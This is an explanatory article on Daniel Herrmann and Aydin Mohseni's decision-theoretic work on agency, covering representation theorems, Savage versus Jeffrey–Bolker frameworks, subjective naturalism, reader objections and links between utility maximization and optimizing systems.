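# Daniel Herrmann and Aydin Mohseni on the formal foundations of agency

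## The two authors and the theory of rational choice they start from

Daniel Herrmann and Aydin Mohseni are philosophers who use decision theory and probability to study agency, or what it is for something to act on beliefs in pursuit of goals. People describe many things this way, including animals, firms and chess programs. Herrmann and Mohseni ask what must be true of a system for such a description to be useful. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), by other researchers, gives a mathematical treatment of attributing goals and beliefs to processes that are partly random. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which Herrmann co-wrote, addresses the question of belief for large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots.

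Herrmann, an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, works on decision theory, formal epistemology (the mathematical study of belief and evidence) and the philosophy of AI. Mohseni is an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Both trained in the Department of Logic and Philosophy of Science at the University of California, Irvine. Herrmann was a doctoral student there in 2022 and later worked at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands. Mohseni finished in 2021, after a master's degree in logic, computation and methodology at Carnegie Mellon and a first degree in interactive media (*curriculum vitae*, 2022). Much of Mohseni's research is about science itself, for instance how a reform that makes each study more reliable can make a whole field less reliable. Mohseni told Carnegie Mellon University that the work on agency and AI is more recent.

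### The writings

Herrmann's writing on the subject goes back to the summer of 2022, when he had a fellowship with PIBBSS, a programme that brings AI alignment researchers together with people from other fields. He and a fellow doctoral student, Josiah Lopez-Wild, worked there with the alignment researchers Abram Demski and Ramana Kumar. On 30 June, Kumar, Demski and colleagues published a list of five possible projects, one of which was to connect choosing well by one's own standards with succeeding in the world. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, posted on 5 August, begins that project, and was written by Herrmann, Lopez-Wild, Demski and Kumar, without Mohseni.

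The 2025 posts appeared on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory* (13 January) argues that we can treat probabilities as degrees of belief and still keep everything useful in talk of objective chances. It follows the statistician Bruno de Finetti and the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who sat on Mohseni's dissertation committee. The central post on agency is *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (4 February). In it, Herrmann, Mohseni and Ben Levinstein (2025) argue for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which everything an agent considers, including her own acts, is a proposition with a probability and a value.

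Other posts on Herrmann's list from those months are less related to agency. "Evolution and the Low Road to Nash" (22 January) is about evolutionary game theory. "Deference and Decision-Making" (27 January), which opens the sequence *Deference and Delegation*, proposes that you should defer to an expert when you would rather have the expert decide for you. "Local Trust" (24 February) extends the idea to experts you trust on some questions but not others, and draws on a paper by Levinstein, Kevin Dorst and Bernhard Salow. "Why Are The Human Sciences Hard?" (18 March) suggests that the human sciences look harder than physics partly because their researchers cannot swap their questions for easier ones, and partly because evolution has already equipped everyone to answer the easy ones.

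That last post is based on an academic paper by Herrmann, Mohseni and Gabe Orona Avakian, but Herrmann's and Mohseni's publication lists show no joint paper on agency. The PhilSci Archive, a repository for the philosophy of science, lists two papers by Herrmann, both with Jacob VanDrunen, and four by Mohseni, none with Herrmann. Herrmann and Mohseni's joint work on agency is a series of posts, each a few thousand words at most, and it relies heavily on a theory that other people developed.

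### Preference, probability and utility

That theory starts from preference. An agent weakly prefers one option to another when she finds it at least as good. If she also finds the second option at least as good as the first, she is indifferent between them. Otherwise, she strictly prefers the first. The theory then adds two kinds of number. A probability, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she believes something, and a utility measures how much she values an outcome.

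The expected utility of an option is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(A)=\sum_i p_i\,u(o_i)$$

Here the $o_i$ are the outcomes that option $A$ might lead to, $p_i$ is the probability of each, and $u(o_i)$ is its utility. Suppose a farmer can harvest today, before the crop is quite ripe, or wait a week and risk losing it to hail. A full crop has utility 100 for her, a ruined one 0, and today's early crop 60. She puts the chance of hail at 30%. Harvesting today has an expected utility of 60, and waiting has 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so she should wait. If a worse forecast changes her beliefs and she now puts the chance of hail at 50%, the expected utility of waiting drops to 50, so she should harvest today even though her values are the same.

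The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* summarizes the theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". Philosophers mostly use it normatively, to say how people should decide, while classical economists often use it descriptively, to say how people do decide. Anyone who wants to know whether an unfamiliar system is an agent needs something closer to the descriptive use, but cannot observe the system's utilities directly and has to find them some other way.

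### What a representation theorem shows

They can come from preferences. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximizing expected utility. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* names the three best-known ones, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, to Savage, and to Bolker. The oldest and simplest is the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in the 1940s. It concerns gambles whose probabilities the agent already knows, and it has four conditions, or axioms:

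- **Completeness.** Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. She never simply lacks a view.
- **Transitivity.** If she finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, she finds A at least as good as C.
- **Continuity.** If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- **Independence.** If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise some third thing, to a gamble that gives B with that same probability and otherwise the same third thing.

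An agent whose preferences over gambles satisfy all four axioms is a VNM agent. The farmer example shows how little the theorem needs to assign utilities. We give the full crop, her best outcome, a utility of 100 and the ruined crop a utility of 0. She then compares today's early crop with a gamble between the full crop and the ruined one. By continuity, there is some chance of the full crop at which she is indifferent between the early crop and the gamble. If that chance is 60%, the early crop has utility 60.

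Every other outcome gets its number in the same way. We can then replace each outcome in any complicated gamble with the gamble between best and worst that she finds equally good. Independence guarantees that she finds the new gamble as good as the original. The new gamble has only the best and worst outcomes, and its chance of the best, on the scale from 0 to 100, is the expected utility of the original gamble. Since she prefers a larger chance of the best outcome to a smaller one, she ranks all gambles by expected utility.

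The scale of the utilities is arbitrary. If we double every utility in the farmer's example and add 10, harvesting today scores 130 and waiting scores 150, so their order stays the same. The theorem fixes utilities only up to changes of this kind, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. It therefore gives no basis for comparing the farmer's 60 with her neighbour's utilities.

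As Kumar and colleagues put it, the theorem lets us represent the agent's preferences *as if* they came from an agent who maximizes expected utility. It gives no reason to think that she calculates anything or has a utility function in her head. It also doesn't settle whether the preferences or the numbers come first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theory's rivals, one can start from utilities and probabilities and use them to determine what to prefer, or start from preferences and derive the numbers.

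The usual theorems have a more awkward gap when the question is agency. They start from the agent's preferences, but an observer of a strange system has only its behaviour. Kumar and colleagues point out that the theorems also assume the observer knows the agent's conceptual space, meaning the distinctions she draws in the world. We can't say that someone prefers the early crop to a gamble on the weather unless we know that she thinks in terms of crops and weather. One of their five projects was to find a theorem that recovers those distinctions from choices, though they acknowledged that there may be no such theorem.

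### Why obey the axioms

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone ought to satisfy its conditions, and people often don't. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many people break independence. They take a sure $1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they also take a 10% chance of $5 million over an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options. No assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both answers right, but the people who give them are not obviously foolish.

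The money pump is a blunter argument for transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap any item for the one she prefers to it. She starts with C. A trader offers her B for C and a dollar, and she accepts. The trader then offers A for B and a dollar, then C for A and a dollar, and she accepts both times. She now holds C again and is $3 poorer. Her preferences give her no reason to refuse another round, and after ten rounds she has lost $30.

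Besides the cycle, the argument assumes that the agent takes each offer on its own, without looking ahead to where the trades lead, that her preferences stay the same while she loses money, and that she dislikes losing it. *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization* gives the example of a person who pays $1 to exchange an apple for an orange and then $1 to exchange an orange for an apple. Under expected utility theory, this person may be irrational, may have no utility function over apples and oranges, or may not value having more money given the same fruit. An observer who sees only the trades cannot tell which. One cycle of trades is also not enough to support the coherence argument, the larger claim that pressures of this sort will push capable systems into maximizing expected utility.

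In a comment on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a reader objected that a theory meant to describe real agents must allow inconsistent and incomplete preferences, and asked what a preference cycle would look like in the Jeffrey–Bolker setting. The reply conceded that the standard formulation assumes complete and consistent preferences. It suggested weakening the axioms while keeping propositions as the objects of preference, and pointed to existing work on degrees of incoherence. This is more a research suggestion than an answer, but it depends on a distinction that Herrmann and Mohseni rely on heavily.

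### Frameworks and decision rules

Herrmann and colleagues observe that "decision theory" can mean either a framework or a decision rule. A framework is the set of mathematical objects used to describe an agent's beliefs, values and options. A decision rule specifies what the agent should choose, given a framework. People who speak of "Savage's decision theory" or "Jeffrey–Bolker" tend to shift between the two meanings.

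Evidential and causal decision theory are different decision rules that can both be stated in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, which is why it is worth keeping the framework and the rules apart. In evidential decision theory, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. To evaluate an act, she supposes that she performs it, updates her beliefs as she would on any other evidence, and works out how good the world then looks. In causal decision theory, she supposes instead that she intervenes to bring the act about, so she judges it only by its effects and not by what it would reveal about things already settled.

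The standard case for telling them apart is Newcomb's problem. An agent sees a clear box with $1,000 in it and a closed box. She may take both, or the closed box alone. Yesterday a predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the closed box if he predicted she would take it alone, and nothing if he predicted she would take both. Her utility equals the dollars she receives. On the evidential rule, taking the closed box alone is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 11,000, so she takes only the closed box. The causal rule holds the contents of the closed box fixed, because her choice can't change them. If $q$ is her probability that the million is there, taking the closed box alone is worth 1,000,000$q$ and taking both is worth 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000, so she takes both whatever $q$ is.

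The two calculations use the same beliefs, values and description of her options, and differ only in the rule they apply. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right. In a 2020 paper listed on PhilPeople, Levinstein and Nate Soares treat the two as the leading contenders, argue that both face counterexamples, and propose a third.

The dispute bears on what one could expect of an artificial agent. Mohseni told Carnegie Mellon University that current frontier models do not look like the agents of the theory, since their "beliefs" and "values" are often incoherent, but that this may change as systems improve. In that case, Mohseni said, there are two puzzles: which theory of rational action such agents will converge on, and which they should converge on. Saying that they will maximize expected utility does not solve either puzzle, because evidential and causal agents both do that but calculate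 expected utility differently, and so end up with different amounts of money in Newcomb's problem.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein set aside the choice of rule and ask which framework suits an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Demski and Scott Garrabrant call this an embedded agent. Traditional models place the agent outside her environment, like someone playing a video game. She knows what each of her moves would lead to, can hold a complete model of the game in her head, and never has to think about her own workings. An embedded agent's model of the world has to fit inside the world, so it must leave things out. She is one of the objects it describes, made of parts that could be altered and may conflict with each other. She also isn't given a function from her acts to their results, because her choice is one of the events she is trying to predict.

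## What a model of an agent should contain: Savage against Jeffrey and Bolker

A model of how an embedded agent sees the world has to include the agent herself, and it should leave out anything she thinks cannot happen. Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein turn these ideas into requirements on a framework for decision theory in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*.

- **Richness.** The model contains every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about herself. If the farmer can think "I will harvest today", she should have a probability for it and, where this makes sense, a value.
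- **Austerity.** The model contains only what the agent thinks is possible. If she is certain that something cannot happen, the theory should not need her opinion on how good it would be.

A framework that meets both requirements is subjectively naturalist. It is naturalist because it treats the agent as one more physical system, and subjective because what goes into the model depends on her own view of the world, which may be wrong. For example, if a farmer believes that ringing church bells drives off hail, her model includes the bells saving crops.

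### Savage's states, consequences and acts

Herrmann and Mohseni first apply the requirements to the theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had assumed that the probabilities were known. But a farmer usually has no known probability of hail to work from, and Savage showed how to derive both her probabilities and her utilities from her preferences.

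Savage divides a decision into states, consequences and acts. States are the ways things might be that the agent cannot control, such as hail or clear weather. Consequences are the results she cares about. An act is a function from states to consequences, which means a rule that assigns one consequence to each state. Waiting a week, for example, assigns a full crop to clear weather and a ruined crop to hail. If the agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function $P$ on the states, and a utility function $u$ on the consequences, such that she weakly prefers act $f$ to act $g$ exactly when

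$$\sum_s P(s)\,u(f(s)) \;\ge\; \sum_s P(s)\,u(g(s))$$

Here $f(s)$ is the consequence of $f$ in state $s$, so each side is the expected utility of an act.

Savage infers the farmer's probabilities from something like bets. If she would rather win a prize if it hails than win the same prize if it floods, she presumably thinks hail is more likely. To allow this comparison for any two events and any prize, Savage's theorem assumes that she ranks every possible act, meaning every function from states to consequences. The philosopher John Broome calls this the rectangular field assumption.

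Even a small problem produces strange acts. With two states and three consequences, there are 3 × 3 = 9 functions:

| | Full crop if clear | Early crop if clear | Ruined crop if clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full crop if hail** | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| **Early crop if hail** | impossible | harvest today | harvest today, burn the crop if clear |
| **Ruined crop if hail** | wait a week | harvest today, burn the crop if hail | burn the field |

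The farmer is seriously considering two of these acts, and could perform three more if she were willing to burn her own crop. She thinks the other four are impossible. Three of them would require a full crop to survive hail, and the fourth would require her to know today whether it will hail next week. With ten states and ten consequences, there would be ten billion acts to rank. The paper's own example is an act that brings nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

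The economist Robert Aumann raised a related objection in a letter to Savage in 1971. Savage replied that such acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that an agent can say whether an act would be attractive even if it isn't available. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, thinks this underestimates the problem. Someone buying life insurance cares about the consequence "the policy pays out and I am dead". The rectangular field assumption requires her to have a view about getting that consequence in states where she is alive, but getting it in those states is a contradiction, not just far-fetched.

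Describing consequences more carefully creates more impossible acts. Savage needs a consequence to be equally good in every state, but lemonade is better on a hot day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the consequence therefore has to become "lemonade in hot weather", and that some act then has to deliver lemonade in hot weather on a cold day. Savage can't delete the impossible acts, because the farmer's preference for a full crop over an early one comes from her ranking of acts that give the same crop in every state, and the act in the top left corner of the table is one of these.

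Savage's theory therefore fails austerity, though later versions come closer to meeting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu obtained essentially the same result in 2018 while assuming only two acts that each give the same consequence in every state.

The theory fails richness because its probabilities apply only to sets of states. "I will harvest today" describes an act rather than a set of states, so the farmer can have no probability for it. But people have beliefs about what they will do, and often plan around them.

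### One algebra of propositions

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a different framework in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its representation theorem. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) states and interprets the theorem. Their theory has only one kind of object, the proposition. "It hails", "the crop is full", "I harvest today" and "by Friday I will be 90% sure of hail" all belong to one collection. The collection is a Boolean algebra, which means if it contains $p$ and $q$, it also contains "not $p$", "$p$ and $q$" and "$p$ or $q$". The agent has a probability for every proposition in it and ranks all of them except the impossible one.

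This gives richness, since the farmer's own acts are among the propositions. It also gives austerity, as shown by the act that yields a full crop if it hails and a ruined crop if it is clear. The closest proposition to this act is "it hails and the crop is full, or it is clear and the crop is ruined". The farmer thinks the first half is impossible, so for her the proposition amounts to "it is clear and the crop is ruined", which is bad news but easy to rank. Jeffrey thought the theory's main virtue was that "it makes no use of the notion of a gamble".

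The value of a proposition is its desirability. Suppose that $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$ are the different ways in which $p$ could be true, exactly one of which holds if $p$ does. Then

$$Des(p)=\sum_i Des(p_i)\,P(p_i\mid p)$$

where $P(p_i\mid p)$ is the probability of $p_i$ given that $p$ is true. The desirability of a proposition is thus an average over the ways it could be true, each weighted by how likely it is if the proposition holds.

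The averaging never reaches a final outcome, because Bolker's theorem assumes that every proposition can be divided further, a property called atomlessness. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, borrows Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. How good the swim is depends on whether the swimmer gets cramp, how bad the cramp is depends on whether she drowns, and so on.

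Demski had already argued for the same framework, but against a different idea, that utility must be a computable function of a complete physical description of the world. Suppose an agent gets 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. As long as she hasn't pressed it, she can't compute her utility from any finite part of the history, but she can assign a probability to pressing it eventually and update that probability as she goes. Demski's argument is therefore about what a limited agent can calculate, while Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein's is about what she must have preferences about.

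### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker's theorem requires the agent's preferences to be complete, transitive and continuous, as in the earlier theories, and adds two axioms. The first is averaging. If $p$ and $q$ cannot both be true and she prefers $p$ to $q$, she must rank "$p$ or $q$" strictly between them. Someone who prefers one museum to another should find "I visit one or the other" worse than surely visiting the first and better than surely visiting the second. If she is indifferent between $p$ and $q$, she must find "$p$ or $q$" exactly as good as each. Averaging is much weaker than the independence axiom because it combines the two propositions using only the probabilities the agent already gives them, not arbitrary proportions.

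The second axiom, impartiality, lets us test whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose $p$ and $q$ are incompatible and both have desirability 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. Let $r$ be incompatible with both, with desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If $p$ also has probability 0.2, then "$p$ or $r$" has desirability 5. If $q$ has probability 0.3, then "$q$ or $r$" has desirability only 4, because $r$ makes up a smaller share of its probability. The agent is indifferent between the two combinations only if $p$ and $q$ are equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer whichever $r$ we use, as long as $r$ is better or worse than $p$ and $q$.

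The axiom is hard to justify without already believing in expected utility. Jeffrey conceded, "The axiom is there because we need it". In *The Logic of Decision*, a talk in Jeffrey's honour, Bolker (1998) calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". That weakens Jeffrey's claim to have done without gambles, although Broome points out that one of Savage's axioms needs the same kind of justification.

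### When an act is evidence about the state

The two frameworks differ most visibly when an act changes the probabilities of the states. Suppose a student can study or relax before an exam. Studying and passing is worth 8 to her, and studying and failing −2. Relaxing and passing is worth 10, and relaxing and failing 0. She thinks she has a 0.8 chance of passing if she studies and a 0.3 chance if she relaxes. Then

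$$Des(\text{study})=0.8\times 8+0.2\times(-2)=6$$

$$Des(\text{relax})=0.3\times 10+0.7\times 0=3$$

so studying is better. But if we treat "pass" and "fail" as Savage's states, relaxing wins. It is better by 2 if she passes and by 2 if she fails, so it has the higher expected utility whatever single probability of passing we use for both acts.

A follower of Savage would say that we chose the wrong states, since states must be independent of what the agent does, and that the right ones describe how her result depends on her choice. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that she would pass either way, a 0.5 chance that she would pass only if she studied, and a 0.2 chance that she would fail either way. Then studying is worth 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × (−2) = 6 and relaxing is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 3, as before.

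This works, but to choose these states we must already know which facts the student believes to be independent of her choice. Savage wanted to infer her beliefs from her preferences, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, the method now requires us to know some of those beliefs at the start. Jeffrey's formula lets her describe the problem as she sees it.

The same freedom causes trouble when an act is evidence for a good result but doesn't help cause it. Suppose that studying has no effect on the exam, and that conscientious students both study more and pass more often. The conditional probabilities could still be 0.8 and 0.3, so the desirabilities would still be 6 and 3, even though studying would waste an evening. Broome concludes that the theory is open to this objection as an account of decision but not of value, since learning that she is going to study would still be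 good news for the student.

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein can answer that desirability belongs to the framework and that one can add a causal decision rule to it. That is fair, but it means the framework alone doesn't settle what the student should do. In Jeffrey's theory, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and Herrmann thinks a model needs more than this to represent how the agent comes to see something as under her control.

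### Readers' objections

One reader argued that Savage's framework can be rich if we stretch its terms. An "act" can be anything the agent ranks, and a "state" can be whatever combines with an act to fix a consequence, so a state need not be a state of the outside world. The authors did not reply, but an answer may follow from the rectangular field assumption. If some states include the fact that the farmer harvests today, then the act of waiting must have a consequence in those states too, and she has to evaluate waiting while harvesting. Stretching the terms this way makes Savage's framework richer but less austere.

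The same reader suggested that Jeffrey–Bolker has stronger conditions, since the agent must supply a structured set of propositions and not just an order of preference. This also went unanswered. It is partly right, because no finite mind contains the endlessly divisible propositions that Jeffrey–Bolker requires. But Savage's theory needs events of arbitrarily small probability as well as the impossible acts, so its conditions are hardly weaker. The reader also proposed weakening one framework or strengthening the other to find out exactly what produces austerity, which seems a good idea.

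Another objection was that *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* excludes zero-probability events from the algebra, even though such events can be possible. If a constant of nature could be any real number in some range, each exact value may have probability zero, yet one of them is the true value. A second reader thought atomlessness might solve the problem but could not say how.

The averaging axiom gives a clearer reason for the exclusion. If $q$ had probability zero, "$p$ or $q$" would be exactly as desirable as $p$, but the axiom requires it to be strictly worse whenever $p$ is better than $q$. The framework can therefore include "the constant lies between these two numbers" but not "the constant is exactly this number". A physicist can entertain the second proposition, so here the formal version of austerity conflicts with richness.

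#### Counterfactuals

Austerity also seems to rule out thinking about what would have happened. Once the farmer has harvested, she is certain that she didn't wait, so "I waited" drops out of her model. The authors accept this and call it a feature. They imagine an agent who must repeatedly choose between two rooms, one with $100 in it and the other empty, and who learns after each choice what was in both. When she says "I should have entered room B", the useful part of her thought is about the next pair of rooms. If the contents of this pair are evidence about the contents of the next, she has learned something about which room to choose, and she can express it without referring to an event she knows didn't happen.

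The reply admits that not every counterfactual can be rebuilt like this, and a reader named two hard cases. In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin, gets heads and asks the agent for $100. Had the coin landed tails, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay on heads. Her only reason to pay is what would have happened on tails, and austerity removes that case as soon as she sees heads. Transparent Newcomb is Newcomb's problem with both boxes clear. If the agent would take both boxes even when she could see the million, the predictor leaves it out and she gets only $1,000.

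The reader asked whether an austere agent would lose the first time and then learn to choose differently in similar situations, but nobody answered. The two-rooms reply doesn't help with a choice the agent faces only once, so the objection stands for anyone who thinks the agent should pay the mugger.

#### The seven envelopes

The longest exchange was about a case with memory loss. Each day for a week, an agent wakes, chooses between two envelopes, one of which contains $100, and then forgets her choice. The money is in a random envelope on the first day, and on every later day it is in the one she did not choose the day before. She has no way to randomize, so she presumably makes the same choice every day and can win only on the first day.

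If her model includes a probability of one half for "the money is in envelope 1 today", she should expect to win 7 × $50 = $350 over the week, but her true expectation is $50. If she thinks envelope 1 is probably empty, she will choose envelope 2 every day, and from the second day on the money will be in envelope 1. The reader concluded that no probability is right, because "today" does not pick out a well-defined event.

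The authors replied that richness doesn't determine which probabilities an agent should have, and only requires the model to include the ones she does have. They added that "today" needs a precise meaning, pointed to existing work on beliefs about one's own place in time, and accepted that in some cases no stable belief may exist. The reader rejected that approach and asked them to require that propositions be well-defined events.

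Memory loss may matter less here than the link between her beliefs and her acts. Whatever she believes about the envelopes determines her choice, and that choice makes the belief false. Such cases will arise in a framework that gives agents probabilities for their own acts. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1991 that such probabilities make no sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites replies by James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that these probabilities are meaningful and that deliberation often needs them.

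#### Incomplete and cyclic preferences

The reader who asked about preference cycles wanted to describe agents who start out inconsistent and change themselves until they are consistent. For agents who lack a view about some pairs of options, the authors recommended a paper by Bradley, but it assumes transitivity, so it doesn't cover cycles. The closest work they knew of was Broome's on combining the preferences of several people, where disagreement can produce cycles. The reader also asked whether Jeffrey–Bolker has a representation theorem without transitivity, and got no answer.

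### What preferences leave open

In the same exchange, the authors conceded that the representation theorem does not give the agent a unique probability function unless we add further conditions. Broome sets out the mathematics. If we give desirability 0 to the proposition that is certain to be true, then for a suitable number $c$ we can replace the probabilities and desirabilities by

$$P'(p)=P(p)\,(1+c\,Des(p)),\qquad Des'(p)=\frac{Des(p)}{1+c\,Des(p)}$$

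and every preference stays the same. Suppose an agent thinks sun and rain equally likely, with desirabilities 1 and −1, and nothing she considers is as bad as −2. With $c=0.5$, sun has probability 0.75 and desirability 2/3, while rain has probability 0.25 and desirability −2. The first description is of someone who has no idea what the weather will be, and the second is of someone who expects sun and hates rain. Both fit everything she prefers.

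Savage's theory avoids this because it also uses preferences over the impossible acts that austerity removes, and these extra comparisons fix the agent's probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the lack of uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored it. We can restore uniqueness by assuming that desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, adding the agent's judgements about which propositions are more probable, or including conditional propositions of the form "if $p$, then $q$". Joyce sees no need for a remedy because he thinks reasonable conditions on preference shouldn't be enough to fix a person's beliefs. But without one, an observer who knows all of a system's preferences and nothing else may be unable to tell what it believes.

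## When calling something a utility maximizer predicts what it will do

We can describe a rock as maximizing expected utility by choosing a utility function that fits whatever it does. For example, we can say that it most prefers to sit still, or to roll if something bumps it. Herrmann, Lopez-Wild, Demski and Kumar use this example in their August 2022 post, *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, to argue that expected utility theory seems to predict nothing by itself.

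We can describe nearly any system as a utility maximizer by assigning a utility of 1 to the history of everything it did and 0 to every other history. But because we read this utility function off the system's behaviour, we can't use it to predict what the system will do next. By contrast, someone who knows that a chess program aims to win can predict that it will beat a beginner, even if they can't predict any of its moves. The four authors want to know when calling something a utility maximizer supports a prediction of that kind. They mention that adding a notion of complexity, so that simpler utility functions count as more plausible, might make the theory weakly predictive. A rock would still count as a utility maximizer, since a preference for sitting still is about as simple as a preference can be.

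### An independent scale of utility

One diagnosis is that the rock has no utility scale, meaning a quantity such as money or food that we can assume a system values before we look at its choices. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this a "measuring stick of utility". We need such a scale to rule out utility maximization in the four authors' example, where a person pays a dollar for each of two fruit swaps that cancel out. Suppose she starts with an apple and $10 and ends with an apple and $8. If she chose each swap because it gave her more utility, the second combination is better for her than the first. So if we assume she prefers more money given the same fruit, no utility function over fruit and money fits what she did. Without that assumption, we could say she enjoys swapping fruit.

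Money suits this purpose because payments add up across trades and more money is usually better, other things being equal. Energy might serve the same purpose for an animal or a machine. With such a scale, the claim that a rock is a maximizer is false rather than empty, since a rock does nothing to get money or energy. The drawback is that we must already know one thing the system values. That is easy for a person, but it is much of what we wanted to find out about an unfamiliar system.

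### Flint's optimizing systems

The four authors therefore looked for a model that already supports predictions about goals, and found one in Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*. Flint defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it.

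Flint's first example is a computer finding the square root of two. The program starts with a guess $x$, calculates the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$, which has its minimum at the root, and moves the guess slightly downhill. From a guess of 1, the slope is −4, and with a step size of 0.001 the next guess is 1.004. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it continues from the new number and still ends at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. This works only from some numbers, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. A guess of −1 leads to −1.414, and a guess of 100 makes the later guesses grow without limit.

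A team of builders with a blueprint is another optimizing system, because if someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls in motion are not, because nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A rock on a beach isn't one either, because it stays as it is, so its target set is no smaller than its basin.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley does qualify, however. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. If we put a barrier across the slope, the ball will stop there, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over. The system with the robot is more robust, meaning it still reaches the target after larger and more varied disturbances. It is also easier to retarget, because a tiny change to the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, and no tiny change to the ball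 would do that. The robot's behavior seems closer to what people mean by having a goal than rolling downhill does.

Flint's definition supplies the missing kind of prediction, because if we know the basin and the target, we can say where the system will end up without knowing how it will get there.

### Joining the two theories

The four authors hoped to show that expected utility maximizers are robust optimizing systems. They also wondered whether maximizers take shorter paths to the target, as when a robot hand solves a Rubik's cube in the fewest turns.

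Their construction starts with trajectories, which are whole histories of a system. Suppose a thermostat is meant to keep a bedroom between 19 and 21 degrees, and we record whether the room is in this range at ten, eleven and midnight. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible trajectories. The event "the room is in range at midnight" is the set of four trajectories that end in range, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. A real room has infinitely many trajectories, but there are standard ways to assign probabilities to sets of them.

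Whole trajectories have utilities too. We could give one point for each bedroom reading in range, so a trajectory's utility is between 0 and 3. Each set of trajectories then has a probability and a desirability, like a proposition in Jeffrey's theory. One difference is that each trajectory has its own utility, so the averaging ends at a final outcome, which never happens in Bolker's version.

In this setting, an agent's goal is a target set. It is less obvious what an act is, and the authors consider three definitions:

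1. At certain times, the agent chooses which of several sets of trajectories to make true. At ten o'clock, for instance, the thermostat makes either "the heater is on" or "the heater is off" true. This fits Jeffrey–Bolker best.
2. The agent chooses the dynamics, or the laws by which the system changes. The thermostat might fix a rule for the whole night that links the heating to the temperature. The model then needs extra propositions about which dynamics hold.
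3. The agent is part of the system, and its design is settled at the start. We compare bedrooms that contain one kind of thermostat with bedrooms that contain another. This is the least natural of the three in Jeffrey–Bolker, although it treats the agent as embedded.

Herrmann liked a reader's suggestion to connect the first and third definitions by including the agent's later choice in the trajectory from the beginning, as a fact that has no consequences until the agent acts on it.

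Using the first two definitions, they hoped to prove that an agent with more acts available makes the whole system a more robust optimizer. Using the third, they hoped to prove that the system becomes more robust as the agent's design gets closer to that of an expected utility maximizer. They proved neither, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

The first version needs at least one more condition, as the example of the farmer who believes that church bells drive off hail shows. Suppose harvesting today is worth 60, and waiting is worth 50 on average because there is a 50% chance of hail. Without any bells, she harvests today. If she can ring them, she waits and rings, expecting a full crop worth 100, but gets 50 on average. An extra option can't make her worse off by her own estimate, because she can ignore it, but it can make her worse off in fact if her beliefs are wrong. *Unsuccessful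 agents*, a page from a research project's wiki, adds that even a real implementation of utility maximization may be in an environment where it can't achieve anything.

Later work has mostly gone in the opposite direction, from behaviour to structure. Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is about whether a system that optimizes robustly must have the internal structure of an agent. Altair acknowledges that the idea is not yet precise enough to be a conjecture. *Robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* proves a limited result of this kind. It treats policies as finite automata, simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, and shows that those meeting certain standards of robustness must share a structural feature.

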